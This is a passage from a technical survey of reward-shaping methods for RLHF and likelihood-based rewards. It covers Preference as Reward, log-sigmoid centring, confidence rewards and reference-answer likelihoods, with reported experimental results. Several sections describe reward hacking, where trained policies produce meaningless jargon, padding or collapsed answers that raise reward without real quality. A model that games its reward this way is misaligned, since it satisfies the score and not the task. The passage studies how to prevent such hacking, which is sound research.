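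Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) apply the economic idea of diminishing returns, where each additional unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty, to reward scores in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. Their best version doubles scores below 0 and replaces a score r above 0 with log(r + 1). They transformed only the harmlessness score, added the unchanged helpfulness score, and trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on the sum. A larger Gemma model then compared its responses with those of a model trained on the sum of the untransformed scores. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformation won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons.

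Most of the benefit seems to come from the heavier penalty on low scores. Without the logarithm above the threshold, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness. Keeping the logarithm but removing the extra penalty cut the helpfulness win rate to 7%, because the model often avoided answering. This is hard to explain from the formula, since flattening the harmlessness reward should leave more room for helpfulness. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues call more principled and scalable than a prompt-dependent reference. It certainly takes less computation, but the offset then determines which responses get the penalty.

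### Preference as Reward

The probability of winning can also serve as the reward without the logarithm. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued for this because it is bounded, so the KL penalty keeps its force even when one response always wins. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, turn the idea into a method for PPO called Preference as Reward. They sample M responses from the reference model and use

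reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref,m))

where y_ref,m is the m-th sampled response and the sum runs over all M. This is the reward model's estimate of how often the new response would beat the reference model's.

Fu and colleagues compared it with other ways of reshaping the score. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The reward model ranked about 70% of held-out pairs correctly. The large language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared each final policy's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with those of the starting model. The win rates below are corrected for answer length, and 50% means no change from the starting model.

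| Method | Reward for a score r | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% |
| Mean and standard deviation | (r − μ)/s | 0.03% |
| Clipping | r, held between μ − s and μ + s | 0% |
| Min-max | (r − min)/(max − min) | 67% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred | log σ(r − r_ref) | 48% |
| Preference as Reward | average of σ(r − r_ref) over 10 references | 71% |

Here μ, s, min and max are the running mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the scores. The policy trained without shaping got much worse. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one such policy answered with a meaningless string of technical and aerospace words.

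Scaling by the mean and standard deviation puts no limit on the reward, so its failure is unsurprising. Clipping sets a limit, but the limit moves with the running mean, so it probably rises as the policy's scores rise. In a separate test of fixed ceilings on the raw score, lower ceilings reduced reward hacking, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1. Min-max scaling keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but a single extreme score shrinks the differences between all the others. It worked for one epoch, but its win rate declined in a second, while that of Preference as Reward stayed high.

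Centring the score on reference responses mattered here too. One sampled reference worked about as well as ten, but applying a sigmoid to the raw score without a reference did much worse.

The table describes policies at the end of training, and some had been better earlier. Fu and colleagues say that Preference as Reward only slightly improves a run's best checkpoint (saved copy of the policy). Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so it matters less when training stops.

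The bound more plausibly works because flattening the reward slows training once responses score well, and because smaller rewards make the critic easier to train. It probably does not work mainly by changing the ideal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, that policy can still multiply the odds between two responses by as much as exp(1/β), which is e^200 at the β = 0.005 used in these runs.

### The role of the critic

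PPO's critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that follows. Very large rewards produce very large errors, which can destabilise the critic and make the advantages unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much steadier in their runs with the bounded reward. They also prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1−γ)², where γ is PPO's discount factor for later rewards. At their setting of γ = 0.999, this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain the result. The variance of a single reward between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25 in any case.

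Better evidence comes from a second set of experiments with four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data. PPO with the unshaped reward collapsed on Gemma2-9B, where the win rate fell to zero, and on Llama-3.1-8B. Preference as Reward was stable on both. Without shaping, advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has a critic but does not clip the probability ratio, also collapsed on both Gemma models, but not on Llama.

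The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. On Gemma2-2B, both rewards were stable. On Llama, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward, but ended near 62% with Preference as Reward. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, 84% to 81%. These results fit Fu and colleagues' view that much of the benefit comes from protecting the critic, though the Llama result shows that shaping can help without one. The comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, which partly undoes the flattening.

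### The disagreement over poor answers

Both methods subtract a reference score and flatten the reward for very good responses, but they treat very bad responses differently. The table shows how much the reward rises for a small increase in the raw score, for a single reference.

| Chance of beating the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid-centred | Preference as Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
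| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues want training to concentrate on prompts where the policy still does badly, so their reward stays steep at low scores. Fu and colleagues want a reward bounded on both sides that rises fastest where the policy starts, close to the reference model. Fu's reward gives little incentive to improve a terrible answer slightly. It also loses the AND property, because a response that wins 50% of the time on each of two qualities gets the same summed reward as one that wins 1% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Summed log-probabilities strongly favour the first response.

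Fu and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid-centred reward did not prevent reward hacking, and their final policy was slightly worse than the starting model. This conflicts with the gains Wang and colleagues reported at every level of KL divergence. Differences in set-up could explain the conflict. Most early responses fall on the steep part of the log-sigmoid curve when the reference is at the 85th percentile, and there the curve behaves much like the raw score. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of β values and compared policies at similar divergences, while Fu and colleagues used one small β for rewards with very different slopes. Their result is good evidence that Preference as Reward is safer at that setting, but it doesn't show that the logarithm is a mistake.

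The better shape may depend on how people use the model. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) study this by first replacing the score with a rank, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that the new response beats. Changing the offset or scale of the scores leaves the rank unchanged. If ties are negligible, the ranks of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this even spread to calculate the sum Z(x) in the ideal policy. It needs only the average of exp(u/β) for u spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is β(e^(1/β) − 1).

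Balashankar and colleagues compare different ways of turning the rank u into a reward. If users see one ordinary sample, both u and log u are close to optimal for the win rate. If a system draws four samples and shows the best, a reward that gets steeper towards the top, such as exp(10u), does better, because only the best sample counts. In training runs, it raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the best existing methods. If an attacker keeps sampling until the model gives a harmful answer, the worst sample matters most, so the best curves are steep at the bottom and log u does better than u. This supports using a logarithm for harmlessness, though not necessarily for general helpfulness.

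### When most responses beat the reference

Flattening the top of the reward weakens the incentive to improve a policy that already scores well. Suppose training could raise a policy's chance of beating the reference from 95% to 99%. The raw score would rise by 1.65, but Preference as Reward by only 0.04. With β = 0.1, the improvement would increase the training objective only if it added less than 0.4 to the KL divergence, compared with 16.5 for the raw score. Wang and colleagues saw this effect on helpfulness, where reaching similar divergences required β values of about 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed reward and 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw one.

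How much useful information a cap discards depends on how accurate the reward model's highest scores are. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted chance of a response beating the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8 and then became unreliable. Above that level, a cap mostly discards errors. The cap also helps show when to stop training, because the reward curve levels off while the policy is still good. With a more accurate reward model, the same cap would discard real differences between good and excellent answers.

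Raising the reference delays the flattening, but if it is too high, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and barely changes the score's shape. With a sigmoid, a reference that is too high puts early responses on the flat lower end of the curve. When Fu and colleagues tested a steep sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, the policy learned slowly at first and still showed reward hacking later.

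Automatic checkers cap the reward, because no answer can score above 1. When the policy solves a prompt every time, all its responses get the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found 443 prompts that had newly reached this point by step 80 of training. Its method added constructed negative responses to make these prompts useful again.

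## Using a model's own likelihood as the reward

The rewards described so far come from human comparisons or automatic checks. A language model assigns a probability to every response, and a reward based on that probability needs neither labelers nor a checker. The behavior this reward reinforces depends on which model supplies the probability.

### The policy's own log-probability

Suppose the reward is the log-probability of a response under the policy that wrote it, r(x,y) = log π_θ(y|x). The expected reward for a prompt is then

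E[r(x,y)] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · log π_θ(y|x) = −H(π_θ)

where H is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. Entropy is zero if one response has all the probability and positive otherwise. Maximising this reward therefore removes diversity until the policy always gives the same response to a prompt.

In the two-response example, where A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2, the expected reward is −0.50. It rises to 0 if the policy always answers A or always answers B, and the starting probabilities determine which of these training moves toward. If p is the probability of B, the gradient with respect to the model's single parameter is p(1−p)·log[p/(1−p)], or −0.22 at p = 0.2. Training therefore makes B rarer because it is already less likely, even though it is the better response.

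A KL penalty doesn't prevent this unless β is above 1, far higher than is usual in RLHF. With this reward, the full objective is

J = (1−β) · E[log π_θ(y|x)] + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

For β below 1, a policy that always gives the reference model's most probable response maximises both terms at once.

Without a KL penalty, even a perfect reward leads to collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising the reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a few if they tie. They cite work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which the text became less fluent and less varied. They also note that a model's most likely output is often poor, and a reward based on the model's own likelihood selects that output.

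### The reference model's log-probability

If the frozen reference model supplies the log-probability, the reward no longer changes during training and the formula for the ideal policy applies:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(log π_ref(y|x)/β) = π_ref(y|x)^(1+1/β)

This squares each probability before rescaling when β = 1, and raises it to the 11th power when β = 0.1. If the reference model gives two responses 60% and 40% of the time, the odds between them go from 1.5 to about 86 (1.5¹¹), a split of roughly 99% to 1%. In the example with A and B, odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the worse answer become about 4 million to 1. The reward and the KL penalty both favour responses that are already likely under the reference model.

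Likelihood is a less reliable reward because the response a model finds more probable is often not the better one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A supervised version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 43.5% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Response length is probably part of the reason.

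### Length bias and averaging

Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, unless the model gave that token a probability of 1. A response of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of 10·log 0.5 ≈ −6.9. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of 100·log 0.9 ≈ −10.5. The short response gets the higher reward, even though the model gave each of its tokens a much lower probability.

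Dividing each response's log-likelihood by its number of tokens gives −0.69 for the short response and −0.11 for the long one, which reverses their order. But averaging also lets the policy raise its reward by adding predictable text. For example, adding 90 tokens of repetition to the short response, each with probability 0.99, lowers the sum from −6.9 to −7.8 but raises the average from −0.69 to −0.08, above that of the long response.

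In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on maths problems. Its answers became too short when the reward was the raw probability of the response, and it padded them with repeated text when the reward was the average log-probability.

Averaging a confidence reward over tokens doesn't reliably preserve response length. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on programming problems with each of four confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens. Its responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, compared with about 5,300 when the reward came from running tests. Words associated with reasoning also became less than half as frequent. This is plausibly because working through a hard problem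 involves many uncertain tokens, so leaving out the work raises the average confidence.

Averaging also doesn't separate quality from familiarity. In *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of "pros and cons" and "cons and pros", which mean the same thing. A model may give the first a higher probability because it is more common in the training text.

### Log-likelihood in preference training

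Log-likelihood is more useful as a reward when human comparisons determine which responses should have a high likelihood. The training then puts β·log π_θ(y|x) into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's score:

loss = −log σ(β·log π_θ(y_w|x) − β·log π_θ(y_l|x))

Liu and colleagues show that DPO without the reference model corresponds to maximising E[r] + β·H, the expected reward plus an entropy bonus. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), so r equals β·log π up to an offset for each prompt. The entropy bonus raises entropy, whereas the reward log π_θ discussed above lowers it.

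Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model with this loss, with DPO, and with a third loss whose reference is the frozen supervised model's probability of the response without the prompt. The third loss rewards a response for being more likely with the prompt than without it, so common phrases receive a smaller reward. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and each method used its best β.

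| Reward in the loss | Score | Output length, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Policy's log-probability | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| Log ratio to probability without the prompt | 13.6 | 1.9 |
| Log ratio to reference model (DPO) | 16.3 | 1.8 |

Using the raw log-probability as the reward led to longer answers here, although training that only maximises it favours short ones. The labelers' comparisons probably explain the difference. If labelers often prefer the longer response, that response tends to start with the lower log-probability, and the policy can rank it first only by making long text much more likely. Liu and colleagues found that the policy gave extreme probabilities to the token that ends a response.

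Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses the average log-probability instead, and requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO from the same entropy-regularised objective, but says that the averaging and the margin are practical additions that don't follow from the theory.

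SimPO can match or slightly beat DPO. Gu and colleagues tested both on small student models learning from larger teachers. With Gemma-2, SimPO won 44.9% of length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons and DPO won 43.8%. With Llama-3, the figures were 32.7% and 31.4%. Their own method did better, at 49.6% with Gemma-2 and 33.6% with Llama-3. It scores the student's responses by the teacher's average log-likelihood, corrected by the probability that the teacher picks each response in a multiple-choice question. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's preferences over whole rankings. The teacher is stronger than the student and has already had preference training, so this is a much more favourable case than a model scoring its own responses.

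SimPO's success on fixed comparisons does not carry over to sampling new responses during training. Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus when training Pythia models to summarise posts. The reward was the reward model's score minus a multiple of the average log-probability. At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty was stable, all three model sizes soon over-optimised the reward, whatever the size of the bonus. Lower learning rates helped two of the sizes, but at least for the smallest model, training without any bonus worked about as well. They ran each configuration only once, so the differences between sizes may be chance. They suggest that SimPO's fixed dataset and margin partly provide the stability that otherwise comes from a reference model.

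### The log ratio as an implicit reward

DPO trains the policy as if the reward were

r(x,y) = β · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The log ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model is called an implicit reward model, since it needs no separate scoring head. Before training, the two models are equal and every response scores 0. After training, the score depends only on how much training has changed a response's probability, so a short or familiar response doesn't score higher just because it was likely from the start. In Liu and colleagues' DPO run with β = 0.01, the log ratio ranked 75% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 61% for the same policy's log-probability.

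Using DPO's implicit reward for RLHF with the same reference model and the same β achieves nothing new, because the ideal policy, π_ref·exp(r/β), is π_θ, the model DPO already produced. The implicit reward is useful for other purposes, such as ranking new responses, where its accuracy can be compared with that of the usual explicit reward model with a linear head.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley–Terry loss and starting from the same six language models. They then tested the reward models on responses with different wording and on different subjects. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

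| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

A smaller experiment shows that the implicit reward can fail on new wording. The preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, with four hand-written versions of each. Both implicit and explicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

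The reason is that an update changes different things in each kind of reward model. Suppose the preferred response is the single token "Yes", the rejected one is "No", and training changes only the last layer. An explicit reward model moves its vector w towards the representation of "Yes" and away from that of "No", so it also raises the reward of responses with a representation similar to that of "Yes", such as "Certainly". In an implicit reward model, the loss depends only on the output values for "Yes" and "No", so the difference in reward between "Certainly" and "Never" does not change. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting, the implicit reward never gets better than chance on unseen tokens. For longer responses, their analysis shows that raising the probability of one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning, which fits the 2% result.

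Razin and colleagues found evidence against a rival explanation, which is that the implicit model has a harder task. Raising its reward for a correct answer also raises the probability of generating that answer, and finding a correct answer is often harder than checking one. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. After training on valid and invalid routes, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit ones, even though they couldn't generate any valid routes.

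A model can learn to recognise correct answers and still almost never produce one. To score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin δ, it needs to raise their total probability by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ = β. If that probability started at one in a billion, such an increase would leave it below three in a billion. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap with explicit reward models, so the log ratio itself is not the cause.

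After chat training, the implicit reward outscored the explicit one on maths and code, 72% to 62%, and Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for this. Their results favour explicit reward models for judging new phrasings of familiar tasks, which is most of what reward models do in RLHF, but don't show that explicit models are better at everything.

### Rewarding a model's confidence

Much work in 2025 and 2026 returns to rewarding a policy for its own confidence, mostly on maths and code problems without known answers. Some methods use the average log-probability of the response as the reward. Others use the negative entropy of the next-token distribution, or self-certainty, which measures how far that distribution is from uniform. A related approach, majority voting, samples several solutions and gives a reward of 1 to those with the most common final answer.

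In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) say that rewards based on a model's own likelihood help only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness. They interpret the reported gains in maths and code as bringing out abilities the starting model already had.

There is also a theoretical argument for this reward, which *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that sufficiently capable models encode a reward function in their parameters. Gu and colleagues derive such a reward by treating a model's output values as estimates of future reward and working backwards to the reward for each token. These rewards add up to the log-probability of the response plus a constant. But the derivation works for any language model, including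 a bad one, so it can't show that the reward measures quality. It also assumes an entropy bonus, and removing that bonus brings back the collapse onto one response.

These rewards do improve models early in training. In He and colleagues' experiments on about 17,000 maths problems, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with the correct answers. On code, Jin and colleagues found that a model rewarded for low token entropy solved 16.6% of test problems after 30 steps, while one trained with real tests solved 15.4% after 100 steps.

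Performance then falls. In the maths runs, accuracy dropped while the reward from voting kept rising. When He and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. On code, the self-certainty run had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Jin and colleagues found that training had raised confidence in both correct and incorrect programs, making confidence less useful for telling them apart.

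Majority voting shows why the process reinforces itself. Under the KL-regularised objective, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every solution with the winning answer by e^(1/β) before rescaling. Suppose the most common answer has a 40% share and β = 0.5. One full update raises the share to 83%, and a second, starting from the new policy, raises it to 97%. Real training steps are much smaller but go in the same direction. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

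He and colleagues call this sharpening and tested it by training on 25 maths problems one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases the model's most likely answer stayed right or wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Wrong labels cause much of the damage. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on majority-vote answers with training on the same answers after masking the wrong ones. Training was stable with the wrong answers masked, but without masking, performance improved and then deteriorated quickly. Masking is not a practical remedy because it requires knowing the right answers.

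Sharpening is not always harmful, and a few of He and colleagues' results are hard to explain if models simply reinforce their mistakes. Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. The small sets moved the policy less far from the reference model. Even training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong improved results on two maths competitions, and the model can't have learned those improvements from correct labels. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the right output format, which would fit this result.

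Confidence rewards therefore work best in a short run on a small set of target problems. Training with majority voting on 40 competition problems raised accuracy on those problems and on another competition, without a collapse. Results were worse when Jin and colleagues trained directly on 279 coding test problems. The decline came later, but accuracy with the self-certainty reward still fell from 16% to 10%.

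Confidence rewards might also serve as a first stage before training with tests. Jin and colleagues switched to training with tests after 50 steps of self-certainty training and reached 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from using tests throughout. When they switched after step 105, they reached only 12.0%. An early switch could therefore save some test-writing, but it didn't produce a better model.

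Variety is part of quality in open-ended writing. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* warns that rewarding a model's confidence pushes it towards common, formulaic text, and proposes a correction.

A model can give itself a better reward by checking its answer than by using the answer's likelihood. He et al. had two Qwen3 models solve arithmetic puzzles, then judge whether their expressions reached the target number, and used these judgments as the reward. Both models became more accurate than when the reward was the average log-probability. The judgments became less reliable around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit them, but later recovered. Checking an expression is easier than finding one, so the judgment can contain information that the answer's probability does not.

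## Using the likelihood of a reference answer as the reward

Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers can reinforce mistakes, because the reward contains no information about the right answer. Many datasets include a reference answer, one known to be good, even where no program can check other answers against it, as with textbook explanations and proofs of theorems. Training can reward the policy for reasoning that makes the reference answer likely.

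The policy receives a prompt x and writes its reasoning z, often called a chain of thought. The training code then puts the reference answer a in the place of the policy's own answer and computes the probability of each of its tokens:

p_t = π_θ(a_t | x, z, a_<t)

Computing the likelihood of a reference answer takes one pass through the network, because the policy doesn't have to generate the answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) points out that scoring the policy's own answer would mostly measure whether that answer agrees with the reasoning before it.

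### The reward formulas

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which uses the probability of the whole reference answer, the product of its token probabilities. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. Other methods use the log-probability, either summed over the answer or averaged over its tokens.

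In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reference answer has three tokens. One attempt at reasoning gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the reward for each attempt, where T is the number of tokens in the answer.

| Reward | Formula | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p_1 · p_2 · … · p_T | 0.006 | 0.032 |
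| Average token probability (RLPR) | (1/T) · Σ p_t | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability | Σ log p_t | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · Σ log p_t | −1.69 | −1.15 |

The product is five times as high for the second attempt, but the average probability barely changes. Yu and colleagues consider the product too sensitive, since a token can have a low probability only because the policy would have chosen a synonym.

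RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The subtracted score is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it alone doesn't change comparisons between them. The limit at 0 does, because all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely than it is without reasoning gets the same reward.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derive a reward for a whole group of samples. Their goal is to raise log E[π_θ(a|x,z)], the log of the answer's probability averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. By Jensen's inequality, the average log-probability over samples of reasoning can't be higher than this, so it is a lower bound. Their method, JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization), gets closer to the goal by averaging the probabilities of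 G samples before taking the logarithm:

R(z_1, …, z_G) = log[(1/G) · Σ π_θ(a|x,z_i)]

Suppose two attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The average of their log-probabilities is −3.5, but the JEPO reward is −0.8 because JEPO averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the successful attempt offsets most of the failure. To credit each attempt separately, JEPO subtracts the reward computed without that attempt, which gives the successful attempt 6.1 and the failed one −0.7. With ordinary log-probability rewards, subtracting the other attempt's reward gives 6.8 and −6.8.

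### Reinforcing the reasoning and training on the answer

The parameters θ determine how often the policy writes each piece of reasoning, and also how likely the reference answer is after it. The gradient therefore has two terms:

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π_θ(z|x) + ∇R]

The term R·∇log π_θ(z|x) is the usual policy gradient, applied to the reasoning. The term ∇R makes the reference answer more probable after the sampled reasoning. If R is the log-probability, ∇R is ∇log π_θ(a|x,z), the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the answer. If R is the raw probability, ∇R is π_θ(a|x,z)·∇log π_θ(a|x,z), so the supervised gradient has little weight when the answer is unlikely.

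Code that treats the likelihood reward as a constant loses the supervised part of the gradient, although treating the KL penalty this way is safe. RLPR deliberately treats the reward as a constant and multiplies it by the score function of the entire response, including the policy's own answer.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a log-probability reward can encourage bad reasoning because it gives full weight to the supervised part of the gradient. If the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left and the right answer is 6, the gradient still trains the policy to write 6 after that reasoning. With the raw probability as the reward, this training signal is weak because 6 is unlikely there. But the signal is also weak for long answers, which are always unlikely.

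### Why exact probabilities reduce noise

Suppose only one string, the reference answer a, counts as correct. After writing reasoning z for prompt x, the policy produces a with probability π_θ(a|x,z), which is also the expected reward from sampling an answer and checking it. Training on this exact probability gives the same average gradient as training on sampled answers with 0/1 rewards, but removes the randomness from sampling the answer.

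If a policy writes two kinds of reasoning equally often, and one leads to the correct answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, the 0/1 reward has a variance of 0.25. The exact probability of the correct answer is either 0.9 or 0.1, which has a variance of 0.16. The remaining 0.09 comes from sampling the answer. Similarly, the variance of the gradient with sampled answers equals the variance with exact probabilities plus a nonnegative term from sampling the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a single sample, and Tang and colleagues prove it when each response's baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt.

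The two methods have different goals when an answer can take several forms. A checker can accept both 8/5 and 1.6, while the probability reward counts only the form in the dataset. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable forms would fix this, but Tang and colleagues note that listing them is usually impractical. Zhou and colleagues found that adding equivalent answers to a maths dataset improved results slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes scoring a generated answer by how likely the model is to produce the reference answer given that answer, so an equivalent or partly correct answer can earn some reward.

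The single reference answer works well when it is short. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with training on the judgments of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks whether two answers match. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the checking model. The smallest model, at 1.7 billion parameters, scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the checking model. The largest model also learned faster with VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to lower variance, but the checking model makes mistakes and its reward included penalties for format and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variance.

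Yu and colleagues tested the reward itself by asking people to mark sampled responses as right or wrong. On 50 general questions, they measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. Hand-written rules did so 61% of the time and a trained checking model 69%, while the average token probability did clearly better than both. On maths questions, the rules already reached 95%.

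### Vanishing probabilities on long answers

If the policy gives each token of a 100-token reference answer a probability of 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of 0.90¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.92, the answer's probability becomes 0.00024. This is a large improvement in prediction, but a reward based on raw probability rises by only about 0.0002. The log-probability rises by 2.2, from −10.5 to −8.3, and the average token probability rises by 0.02.

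The multiplier on the supervised part is just as small, so neither part of the gradient changes the policy much, and lower variance doesn't help. Sampling an answer and requiring an exact match would do no better, because the policy would almost never reproduce a long reference answer word for word.

In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, using the product of token probabilities as the reward hurt performance when answers varied in length. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, before training. It scored 55.4% after training with the average token probability, but only 33.5% with the product. VeriFree, which uses the product but leaves out long answers, reached 47.6% on the same test.

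### A comparison on short answers

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of these rewards. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on two maths datasets with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The policy generated 32 pieces of reasoning for each problem, and the baseline for each piece was the average reward of the other 31.

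The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over two runs. In each pair, the first number is for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and the second is for ordinary sampling. The last column gives the range of perplexity over the four settings. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, so lower is better.

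| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17 / 11 | 21 / 17 | 10 / 5 | 14 / 11 | 8.9–137 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14 / 10 | 18 / 12 | 10 / 5 | 12 / 6 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Sampled answer, checked | 43 / 41 | 56 / 55 | 29 / 29 | 38 / 39 | 8.3–35 |
| Probability | 44 / 41 | 56 / 53 | 32 / 28 | 39 / 37 | 5.9–15 |
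| Average token probability | 44 / 38 | 57 / 47 | 31 / 22 | 39 / 29 | 2.0–3.7 |
| Log-probability | 43 / 35 | 57 / 44 | 32 / 18 | 38 / 26 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Average log-probability | 44 / 35 | 56 / 42 | 32 / 18 | 38 / 26 | 1.6–2.3 |

With greedy decoding, all the likelihood-based rewards did about as well as checking sampled answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a small advantage for the likelihood-based rewards, but most of the differences are one or two points, and checking did better on Llama and MATH when they used four samples per problem instead of 32.

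Under ordinary sampling, the log-probability reward scored 7 to 13 points lower than checking, because it trains the policy to give each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right. Suppose that after some reasoning the right answer is 6 with a 60% chance and 7 with a 40% chance. The expected log-probability is highest when the policy gives the two answers these probabilities, while the expected probability is highest when it always answers 6. Greedy decoding picks 6 in both cases and is right 60% of the time. Sampling from the policy trained on log-probabilities is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

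The same policy has much better perplexity, because it never gives the right answer a probability near zero. Raising a right answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to a log-probability reward but only about 0.01 to a probability reward. On Qwen and DeepScaleR, training with the checker raised perplexity from 13 to 35. Perplexity matters to someone who uses the probabilities as a measure of confidence, but a user who wants one correct answer cares about accuracy.

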